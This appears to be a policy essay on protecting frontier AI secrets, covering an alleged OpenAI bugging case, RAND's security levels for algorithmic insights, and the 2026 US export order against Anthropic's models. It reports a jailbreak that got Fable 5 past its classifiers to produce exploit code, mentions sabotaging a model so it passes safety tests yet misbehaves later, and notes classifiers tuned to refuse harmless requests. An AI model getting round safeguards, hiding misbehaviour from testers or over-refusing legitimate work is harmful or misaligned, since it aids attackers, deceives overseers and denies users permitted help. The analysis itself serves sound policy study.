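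The evidence of a Saudi connection comes mostly from a court filing described in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. A member of the Saudi royal family had urged Alfozan on WhatsApp to join a new AI initiative in the kingdom. He agreed, but wanted to stay at OpenAI until his stock vested. When the FBI arrested him, he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for a flight three days later. Recruiting someone for a job is lawful, and these messages don't show that anyone asked him to record meetings.

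Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, report that his lawyers said he was about to begin parental leave, that he had travelled to Saudi Arabia and back 20 times in five years, and that the electronic devices in his home monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse still kept him in jail in October, partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay his entire bond, so he might lose nothing by fleeing.

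In November prosecutors acknowledged they knew of no evidence linking Alfozan to espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign state. Tse then agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer.

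Both statements can be true, because the interception charge requires only that he secretly recorded people, while a charge under the Economic Espionage Act would also require proof of whom he meant to benefit. Prosecutors have not closed the investigation. They accused the defence of assuming "without support" that it was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. They also asked a judge to return him to custody, citing his extensive contacts with Saudi officials, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). The court has scheduled his trial for 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to seek a delay.

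Senior officials have presented the case as a matter of national security from the start. Attorney General Todd Blanche called it an alleged attempt by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications. Jay Clayton, who leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, cited it as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States. Asianet Newsable noted that he did not claim a state was behind it. Prosecutors can charge a link to a state when they think they can prove one. In November a grand jury indicted a Russian, Igor D'iu, for acting as an agent of a foreign government while gathering information on a Silicon Valley technology and defence company, according to the Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026).

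So far there is no public evidence that anyone except Alfozan received the recordings. If the discussions had been classified, OpenAI would have had to hold them in a secured room that bars personal electronics. Alfozan would also normally not have qualified for a clearance, because he is not yet a US citizen. Export controls would have done less to keep him out, because the deemed-export rules do not cover permanent residents, and he has been one since 2020.

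### Whether unreleased models are the main target

Toner based her case for protecting trade secrets on the effects she expected from advanced AI rather than on any particular theft. In May 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, published by CSET, she said the companies aimed to build AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields. Their chief executives expected to succeed within two to five years and then to go on to superintelligence. Even if those forecasts were too optimistic, she said, AI at that level would reshape the economy, politics and relations between countries, so she wanted both protection and monitoring.

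The opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that the greatest danger is China stealing unreleased models, which companies are still testing or use only for their own research. These models are likely to be stronger than anything on the market, and some may be able to automate AI research. Chinese developers could also distil a stolen model into smaller ones that need fewer chips, which would weaken American export controls. Spies with access to a model in training might also sabotage it so that it passes safety tests but misbehaves later.

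The public cases provide little support for this account of what a thief would gain, though it is plausible. Ding took hardware and software designs, the hacker read a discussion forum, and prosecutors accuse Alfozan of recording conversations. None is known to have obtained the weights of an unreleased frontier model. Perhaps companies guard weights better, or thieves find conversations and documents easier to take. Someone may also have copied an unreleased model without being detected.

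The article recommends that intelligence agencies warn companies about foreign operations, that one federal agency lead on the industry's security, and that officials learn more about internal models. It does not ask for classification. It warns that without these steps, Chinese hackers could come to know more about America's best AI than its own national security leaders do. Toner's call for monitoring addresses the same problem.

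### Thefts that never become public

Public cases are a poor guide to how much spies have stolen, because successful spies avoid discovery and victims often have reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 intrusion but not the public, who learned of it from a newspaper more than a year later. A government that discovers foreign spying may also prefer to watch the spy or protect its sources rather than prosecute.

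The people who get caught may also be the less skilful ones. Ding used his own Google account to steal from Google, and the recorder at OpenAI was hidden in toilet paper. An intelligence service could work more carefully and for longer. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the implosion design in 1945, but investigators identified him only in 1949, from decrypted Soviet messages. The US government kept those decryptions secret until 1995.

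The lack of proven thefts by states does not show that AI companies' secrets are safe or that China already has them. A rival's sudden progress would not prove theft, because independent research or distillation could produce the same improvement.

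## RAND's 2026 standard for protecting algorithmic insights

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the most detailed public account of what it would take to protect algorithmic insights from both disgruntled employees and foreign intelligence services. Security measures that stop an employee may do little against an intelligence service. The study builds on an earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which described five levels of security for the file that holds a trained model. It keeps that report's five classes of attacker and adds measures for knowledge that exists in people's heads, in messages and on whiteboards.

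The levels are benchmarks rather than a standard in the strict sense, and the study warns companies not to use them as a compliance checklist. It describes what a company would probably have to do to keep a particular insight from a particular attacker, so it is evidence of how demanding secrecy would be. It takes no position on which insights, if any, deserve protection.

### Examples of insights

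The study covers insights that developers use to train a model, improve a trained one, or run one more cheaply. An appendix gives examples of each kind from published research, so they illustrate what a company might hide rather than anything it is hiding now.

One training example is activation recomputation. Adjusting a network's weights requires the intermediate results from each layer, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. With recomputation, the training program discards many of these results and recalculates them when needed. This takes more computation, but a larger model fits on the same chips. Another example is the discovery that some developers had been training models that were too large on too little text for their compute. This insight can be stated in one sentence, but it can change the whole plan for an expensive training run.

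Low-rank adaptation improves an existing model. Ordinary further training may change every number in a large grid of weights, but low-rank adaptation keeps those numbers fixed, trains two much thinner grids and adds their product to the large one. If the large grid measures 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin ones are eight numbers wide, the developer trains 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. A small team can therefore adapt a large model on modest hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that methods that need so little computing power might warrant particular attention, because individuals could use them to strengthen models that anyone can download.

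Speculative decoding makes a trained model faster. A small model drafts the next few words, and the large model checks them all at once, which takes less time than generating them one by one.

How hard an insight is to protect depends partly on how many people need it. A company might keep a new training idea within a team of five, but the engineers who run its servers have to know about speculative decoding. The same insight may also exist as code, as a written explanation and in its inventor's memory, and a thief would steal each of these in a different way. For that reason, RAND did not try to match particular protections to particular kinds of insight.

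### Twenty experts and 44 routes

The judgments behind the levels come mainly from 20 specialists. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed separately. They judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and which defences would work. The researchers turned these yes-or-no answers into five-point scores and compared the scores to find levels where the defences seemed too weak or stronger than necessary. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, and later asked participants and people from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to comment on a draft.

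Nearly all the participants were security specialists. Three were experts in human intelligence, meaning espionage through people, and only one was listed under AI research. The group was better placed to judge how a thief might work than how much a defence would slow research. The study doesn't include the scores for individual attacks, so readers cannot check how closely the experts agreed.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes, in nine classes, by which a company could lose an insight. Four classes concern computer systems: running unauthorised code, misusing genuine passwords and other credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks on or through AI systems, espionage through people, surveillance and interception, physical intrusion, and attacks through suppliers.

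Thirty-eight of the routes come from the 2024 study of weights. Most of the six new ones involve watching, overhearing or questioning people, which would be impractical for stealing a file of several terabytes. A hidden transmitter sending 1,000 bytes a second would need more than 60 years to send a two-terabyte weights file, but only about three seconds to send a page describing a training method.

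The experts rated several routes as feasible for every class of attacker, even an amateur with a few days and $1,000. These included exposed passwords, badly configured systems, employees tricked into giving access, former employees, and compromised open-source software. According to the study, such attacks need little technical skill and succeed mainly because of human error and weak company procedures. The study cites 2016 experiments at 46 companies in which testers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking and succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts.

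AI assistants create a newer weakness. A coding assistant that can search all of a company's code may show an employee part of a method that the employee isn't allowed to open. Fixing ordinary weaknesses like these is cheap compared with constructing a sealed building, and a company that neglected them would get little benefit from the building.

### A researcher's day at each level

Each level is meant to stop one class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table lists the resources an attacker has for a single operation. An insider at level 3 has far less money and help than a crime syndicate, but already has access.

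| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources | How teams share a sensitive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Any employee can open it |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Managers decide who needs to see it |
| 3 | Crime syndicate, well-resourced terrorist group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Other teams get a summary through a monitored channel |
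| 4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Two people approve a summary with a traceable mark |
| 5 | Most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Staff carry a summary between isolated buildings |

The standard illustrates the levels with an imaginary researcher, Dr Chen, who helps choose a company's training data. Another team has found a way to train equally capable models with much less compute, and she needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data. At a company with no precautions, a colleague pastes the entire method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she saves it on her laptop.

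At level 1 the company encrypts and logs its messages and requires more than a password for access, but she can still open the other team's files. At level 2 she asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader, and she receives a summary that answers her question without giving the full method. Sharing still depends on the managers' judgment. The company also manages the phones and laptops that staff use for such work and trains them to recognise attempts to extract information.

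Dr Chen's working day changes noticeably at level 3. Each team becomes a formal compartment with a codeword, a list of members and its own confidentiality agreement. A member of the other team writes the summary, and a monitoring system raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything. Dr Chen can't use her own laptop for research, plug in a memory stick or leave sensitive papers on her desk. The company screens new staff for sensitive jobs, and software watches for unusual behaviour. Defence contractors already work under similar rules.

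At level 4, two people must approve the transfer. Dr Chen's copy carries a mark that identifies her if it leaks, and her computer applies the same restrictions to anything she writes from it. Her secure work area has no wifi, she leaves her phone outside, and guards may search her bag when she goes home. She needs permission for foreign travel and must report relationships that could expose her to pressure. The company reviews papers and blog posts that touch on sensitive work, and lets her work remotely only from approved fixed locations. It may also plant slightly false versions of its methods to identify a leaker, but these could mislead honest colleagues.

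At level 5, a researcher who requests information from another compartment does not know who works there. Administrators who cannot see the technical content pass on her request. Two researchers prepare a summary in an isolated building, shielded so that its equipment gives off no readable signals. A security officer reviews the summary, and staff hand it over on a storage device with two people present. Researchers in the most sensitive compartments belong to only one at a time and may have to wait before moving to another. They need a government clearance or equivalent vetting. They can't work on insights from home or discuss them outside approved areas, and the company may forbid some travel or require them to live on or near the site.

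Even these measures come with less assurance than those at the lower levels. A level 4 system can "likely" stop most standard operations by leading state agencies. For level 5, the study says only that someone "could plausibly" claim it would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

Levels 4 and 5 also take a long time to prepare. Companies must construct specialised buildings and get them officially approved, set up vetting, and check their hardware suppliers. RAND therefore advises companies that may need such protection to start planning years ahead. But rivals may rediscover a method within months, as DeepSeek probably did with the main idea behind o1. A building that takes three years to complete would come too late for most of today's secrets, so it makes sense only if a company expects its later discoveries to be worth protecting.

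### Why compartments are central

In the 2024 study, companies at level 2 and above store weights only on servers, so stealing a laptop yields no weights. Researchers need insights to do their work, and have them on their computers, in their notes and in their memories. Protecting insights therefore restricts people's daily work, which makes it more disruptive than protecting weights. Each insight level also includes the measures of the corresponding weights level, so the restrictions are added to those for weights.

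A company cannot lock up what its researchers know, but it can try to limit how many of them know all its methods. Suppose a company has 400 researchers who all know its methods, and a spy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of recruiting each one. The spy has about a 33 per cent chance (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰) of recruiting at least one researcher, who can reveal every method. If the company instead divides the researchers into four separate compartments of 100, the spy has about a 9.5 per cent chance of getting into any particular compartment and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance (0.095⁴) of getting into all four.

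The chance of losing at least one compartment is still 33 per cent. Compartments work well for a method made of many parts, such as a complete training process, because a rival needs most of the parts. They help less if the company's main advantage is a single compact idea like the transformer, because the recruit may belong to the compartment that has it.

The experts strongly agreed that insights need to be compartmentalized and that people are a primary risk. They also largely agreed on levels 1 and 2, but were divided over the expensive measures. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielded buildings were necessary or worth the money, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against states. The experts disagreed more sharply about measures that would harm productivity and company culture. Both sides generally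 accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be disruptive, but they disagreed about whether the insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption, a question the authors leave to companies.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on a five-level RAND scale, according to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah. The *Financial Times* cited two people familiar with the matter and said security assessments had warned of significant risks from Chinese and other state-sponsored hackers. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

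The Reuters story does not specify which RAND scale the newspaper meant. It was probably the scale for weights, which had been public since 2024 and was much better known. In that case, the companies' insights may be less secure than their weights. Under RAND's definitions, the insights cannot be at a higher level than the weights, because a company must meet level 3 for weights before it can meet level 3 for insights.

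A company at level 3 should be able to stop most criminals and insiders, but not a standard operation by a leading state agency. RAND estimates that each of the most capable states can carry out more than 100 such operations a year. If the report is accurate, neither company is ready for the adversary that advocates of state secrecy worry about most.

Thiergart (2025) gave an earlier estimate in *Security*, a talk from May of that year. She thought most frontier companies were completing level 2 and moving towards level 3, a few of the most advanced might have begun some level 4 work, and others were much further behind. Together with the *Financial Times* report, her estimate suggests that the leading companies improved by at most about one level in 19 months, but both accounts are informal and may have used different criteria.

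### Whether anyone could reach level 5

Thiergart co-leads the Security Level 5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. It wants American AI companies to have the option of level 5 security by about mid-2028, three years after her talk. She thinks this is very difficult but possible if companies, data-centre operators and the government work together. The government could reward progress with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations, and intelligence agencies could test the defences.

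Thiergart's talk was mainly about weights and data centres, but she called algorithmic secrets much harder to secure. She thinks AI companies cannot simply copy several of the government practices that RAND's top level for insights relies on, because clearances take too long and few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. She hopes to adapt government methods where possible and invent substitutes elsewhere. Even if the task force succeeds with weights, companies may be unable to protect their insights to the same level.

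Staffing is probably the hardest obstacle. At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit access to certain insights to people cleared by one country and rule out routine sharing with foreign staff. Thiergart says a very high proportion of the technical staff at American AI companies are not US citizens, and the companies could not replace those in critical positions. Excluding Chinese nationals would make it harder for China to recruit or threaten someone with access. But companies would also lose some of the people who make the discoveries, and some of them might take their knowledge to a competitor. Thiergart would rather design new checks for anyone who wants to work for the American side.

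Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a less ambitious aim for information security, which is to keep the weights of the most advanced models from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They rely mainly on deterrence, through the threat of sabotage, to restrain rival superpowers. They list countering insiders and balancing security with productivity among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

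Level 3 on RAND's scale is designed to stop well-resourced terrorists and insiders, and stopping a small state with a capable intelligence service might require level 4. Defending against these attackers is far more realistic than reaching level 5, and it suits model weights well because a terrorist group could run a stolen model. It offers little to those who want to protect training methods, which are useful mainly to large companies and states.

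Companies that want to go further would probably need public help. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities* that hostile states pose a greater threat than any single company can handle. They want the government to share classified warnings with AI companies, adapt its vetting of staff, and help pay for protection that makes no commercial sense for one firm. The more than 20 leaders and experts they consulted rated a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important. Three of the authors also worked on RAND's study of insights, and others work for a company that sells security tests to AI laboratories, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. The paper is therefore not independent support for the RAND study, but its point about cost is sound, because a company that pays for level 5 bears the whole expense while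 much of the benefit goes to the country.

### What compartments cost in research speed

Estimates of how much compartmentalization slows research are mostly guesses. Thiergart says the extreme form common in government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs", but gives no figure. The RAND study also describes the lost productivity without measuring it, and Aschenbrenner's 10 per cent slowdown was only an illustration.

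During the Second World War, Richard Feynman supervised a group of young technicians doing calculations for the atomic bomb at Los Alamos. He recalled that at first nobody had told them what the numbers were for. After the laboratory got permission to explain, they invented better procedures and solved nine problems in three months, compared with three in the previous nine months. That is a ninefold increase in speed, though it comes from one man's memory of one group. Scientists at Los Alamos could discuss their work across teams more freely than people elsewhere in the atomic project, which helped research but also helped Klaus Fuchs pass secrets to the Soviet Union.

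AI research could suffer in a similar way, because a result about training data may matter to someone designing a network, as in Dr Chen's case. She gets an answer at every level, but from level 2 onwards someone else decides what it contains. If she has asked the wrong question, she may never see the detail that would have revealed her mistake. Two compartments may also repeat the same failed experiment, which at frontier scale wastes chips as well as time.

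Whether secrecy is worth the delay depends on how much it slows rivals. If it slows a company's own research by 10 per cent for two years, the company loses 2.4 months of progress. At 30 per cent, it loses 7.2 months, slightly more than the average seven-month gap Epoch AI found between the best Chinese models and the American frontier. For the company to keep its lead, secrecy would have to set its rivals back by at least as much. That is plausible if they depend heavily on stolen methods, but unlikely if they mostly make their own discoveries or learn from published papers.

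A company can reduce the burden by protecting only a few insights. For example, it could put one small team under level 4 rules and leave everyone else at level 2. Someone then has to decide early which results will matter, and the NSA's failure to see the importance of Rivest's research proposal shows how difficult that is. Restricting too much slows the whole company, but if managers wait until a method has proved its value, many employees may already know it.

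Compartments can also weaken oversight, because a researcher who sees only one part of a project may not realise that the whole is dangerous. From level 2 up, RAND's standard includes protection for employees who report security concerns, but at level 4 the company also reviews what its staff publish and may monitor their communications. A government that required these measures would need to give independent inspectors access to every compartment. Those few inspectors would then have the broad knowledge that compartments are supposed to prevent.

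## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to let foreign nationals use its two newest models without a licence. This was a restriction imposed by the government, whereas RAND's security levels are precautions that a company takes to protect its own secrets. The order lasted 18 days and covered the use of finished models, not the methods used to build them. It is still the strongest control the government has publicly placed on a private company's AI, and officials could try to use the same legal power to restrict an unpublished training method.

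### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which the company considers better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to refuse many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still find nothing dangerous.

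Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

After the government learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg obtained a copy, which News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes. Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before it sent either model to any country or released it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. According to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*,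 the company had less than 90 minutes to comply.

Because the law treats a release to a foreign national inside the United States as a deemed export, the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order would also cover a Canadian engineer at an American bank. The company therefore turned off both models for everyone that night and left its older models running.

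### The dispute over the danger

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. The company had seen a demonstration in which the jailbreak revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It added that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that no frontier company could release anything new if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set up a fair and transparent process for it.

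*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), summarises the administration's side as given by David Sacks, the former White House adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak could turn Fable 5 into a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused.

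Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre.

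Anthropic later repeated the demonstration with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep anything in Amazon's report from China. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the public cannot read the report. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers examined both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with Kessler's account, unless officials had evidence they did not disclose.

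Officials did have reason to worry about the underlying model. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, a claim he attributed to the head of the NSA. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) cites an Associated Press report that the model found these weaknesses in an authorised test. An official who had heard this might reasonably treat even a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards as a warning. The stronger objection to the order is that Lutnick restricted one company's model when other models had the same capabilities the jailbreak had revealed.

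The order also came during a quarrel between the government and Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) recounts that President Trump told agencies in February to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon had refused Anthropic's terms, which ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and it later designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge struck down one designation in August, while an appeals court upheld another in September. Rozenshtein notes that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the export order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. None of this proves that the order was retaliation, but Lutnick gave no reasons that would let outsiders rule that out.

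### How the controls ended

Anthropic and the government then negotiated for more than two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees. He wrote that the company had made "significant progress" and had promised to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Until then, some of the people best placed to repair the safeguards could not lawfully use the models.

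Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead. However, the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

On 30 June Lutnick wrote that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick described the talks as a way to ensure that the model had "alignment" with American interests.

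In addition to the classifier, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas important to national security, and to let them test the safeguards before release. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work, but the company announced the expanded commitments on the day it got its product back.

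### Whether using a model counts as an export

The department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for something it could do without one. The requirement applies at once, with no public notice or chance to comment. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler said the letters don't need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

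The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a Commerce Department regulation, lets the department require a licence if an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Lutnick used this regulation to restrict every foreign person in the world, which the firm says has no precedent.

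The harder legal problem is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model. They send questions over the internet and get answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote use, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

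*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, addresses the government's best reply, which is that users can distil a model from its answers and so extract its technology a little at a time. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct from it the source code that programmers wrote. By the same reasoning, a company that answers questions through a chat service has not released its model's technology merely because a determined user might distil it.

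Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, in which a model's answer might itself be an export if it helped someone build a cyber weapon, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Zhang and Henderson make a similar argument about nuclear secrets in a model's answers. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, including their answers about cooking or tax, and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

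Legion, a legal software company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). The government withdrew the order a week later, probably before a judge could consider it, and no ruling on its legality has become public. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had also sent Lutnick 12 questions, including whether he had followed the consultation and notice procedure that Congress requires for controls on emerging technology, and whether models that anyone can download had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

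The legal case for the order was therefore weak for ordinary users. It was much stronger for Anthropic employees who could open the weights, and it would probably be strong for an algorithmic secret. An unpublished training method is information for developing software, which fits the definition of technology far better than a conversation with a chatbot. The department could try sending a similar letter about such a method, and the company's foreign researchers would then need licences to read about it. No such letter is publicly known. A successful one would come close to classifying private research, which Executive Order 13526 does not allow, although the owner could still escape the restriction by publishing the method.

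### The 2025 controls on model weights

The government had tried a more orderly approach in January 2025, when the Biden administration, in its last days, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Besides limiting chip exports, the rule put model weights on the control list for the first time, covering closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies would have needed a licence to send those weights to most countries, with an exception for firms based in the United States or 18 close partners, such as Britain and Japan.

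A common approximation is that training a language model takes six calculations per weight for each token of text. A model with a trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 1.02 × 10²⁶, calculations, which is just above the threshold. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula includes only the weights active for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active weights and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a thirtieth of the threshold.

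A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as algorithms improve. At the rate RAND cites, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ calculations two years later using an eighth of the compute, so the rule would not apply. The threshold works best if the better algorithms stay secret, so the two kinds of control depend on each other.

The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, because guarding its weights would achieve little when anyone could download a better model. Each strong open-weight release, whether Chinese or American, would have reduced the number of closed models the rule covered.

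Companies never had to comply with the rule, because on 13 May 2025, two days before its main requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation. When the same administration wanted to restrict Fable 5 a year later, it no longer had a published category for AI models and instead sent a private letter to one company.

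### Why published methods escape control

Export regulations generally exempt published information, so the department cannot require a license for a training method once it appears in a public paper, however valuable the method is. An "is informed" letter cannot change this, because it can apply only to items already subject to the regulations. DeepSeek's paper on GRPO, for example, is free to read in Moscow, and an American engineer can discuss its contents with a colleague from there.

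The exemption covers only what the paper contains. If a company's engineers have found better settings for a published algorithm, or know which steps usually fail, that unpublished knowledge could remain under control. But nobody can undo the publication. If a government persuaded a journal to withdraw a paper, it would draw attention to the paper and leave every downloaded copy in place.

The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have claimed this exemption for Fable 5, which it had distributed widely. That argument is weaker than it would be for a paper, because the public could use the model but had never received its code or weights.

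On 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would have banned imports of AI technology and intellectual property from China and exports of them to China, and forbidden Americans to do AI research in China or with Chinese institutions. Anyone who broke the trade bans could have faced up to 20 years in prison. The bill also provided for fines of up to $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies, and offenders could have lost federal contracts and grants.

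Critics warned that downloading DeepSeek's model might count as a criminal import under the bill. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it appears to have stalled, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. It would also have been a poor way to protect American secrets, because the leading American companies already withhold their best methods from China. Chinese companies publish many of theirs, so a ban on exchange would have kept more ideas from American researchers than from Chinese ones.

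### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before his administration restricted Fable 5. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), begins by promising not to stifle AI companies with burdensome regulation. Developers who join its voluntary 30-day review work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. This early access is meant to let defenders of important computer systems fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them.

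BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, says that some in the industry had asked for 14 days rather than the 90 in an earlier draft. The final text also gave a role in the consultations to the Commerce Secretary, who soon acted against Anthropic.

After that, companies had less reason to believe that participation was optional. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes the review as a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls. In July, a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

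On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release, and called it a short-term step towards wider access.

A private letter lets the government act before a dangerous model spreads, and the government can withdraw it just as quickly if the company fixes the problem. Congress could not have passed a law in the three days after Fable 5 came out. But nobody outside the negotiations knows what standard a model has to meet, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may hesitate to challenge an order in court. Members of both parties told Kessler they would like more rulemaking. He expected further rules on frontier releases, but doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

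The Congressional Research Service's account, updated on 14 October, lists no further export order against an AI model, and none had come to light by December 2026. That may mean the threat of another order was enough, or that officials concluded the June order was a mistake.

### Foreign researchers in American laboratories

Cutting off Anthropic's foreign staff revived an older worry in the industry. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report in *The Information* that administration officials had considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models. Companies objected, and the June executive order did not include such a ban.

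American institutions had a lot to lose because many of their AI researchers and students came from abroad. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022. Among those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. In 2023 the National Foundation for American Policy, which favours immigration, found that international students made up about 70 per cent of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields at American universities.

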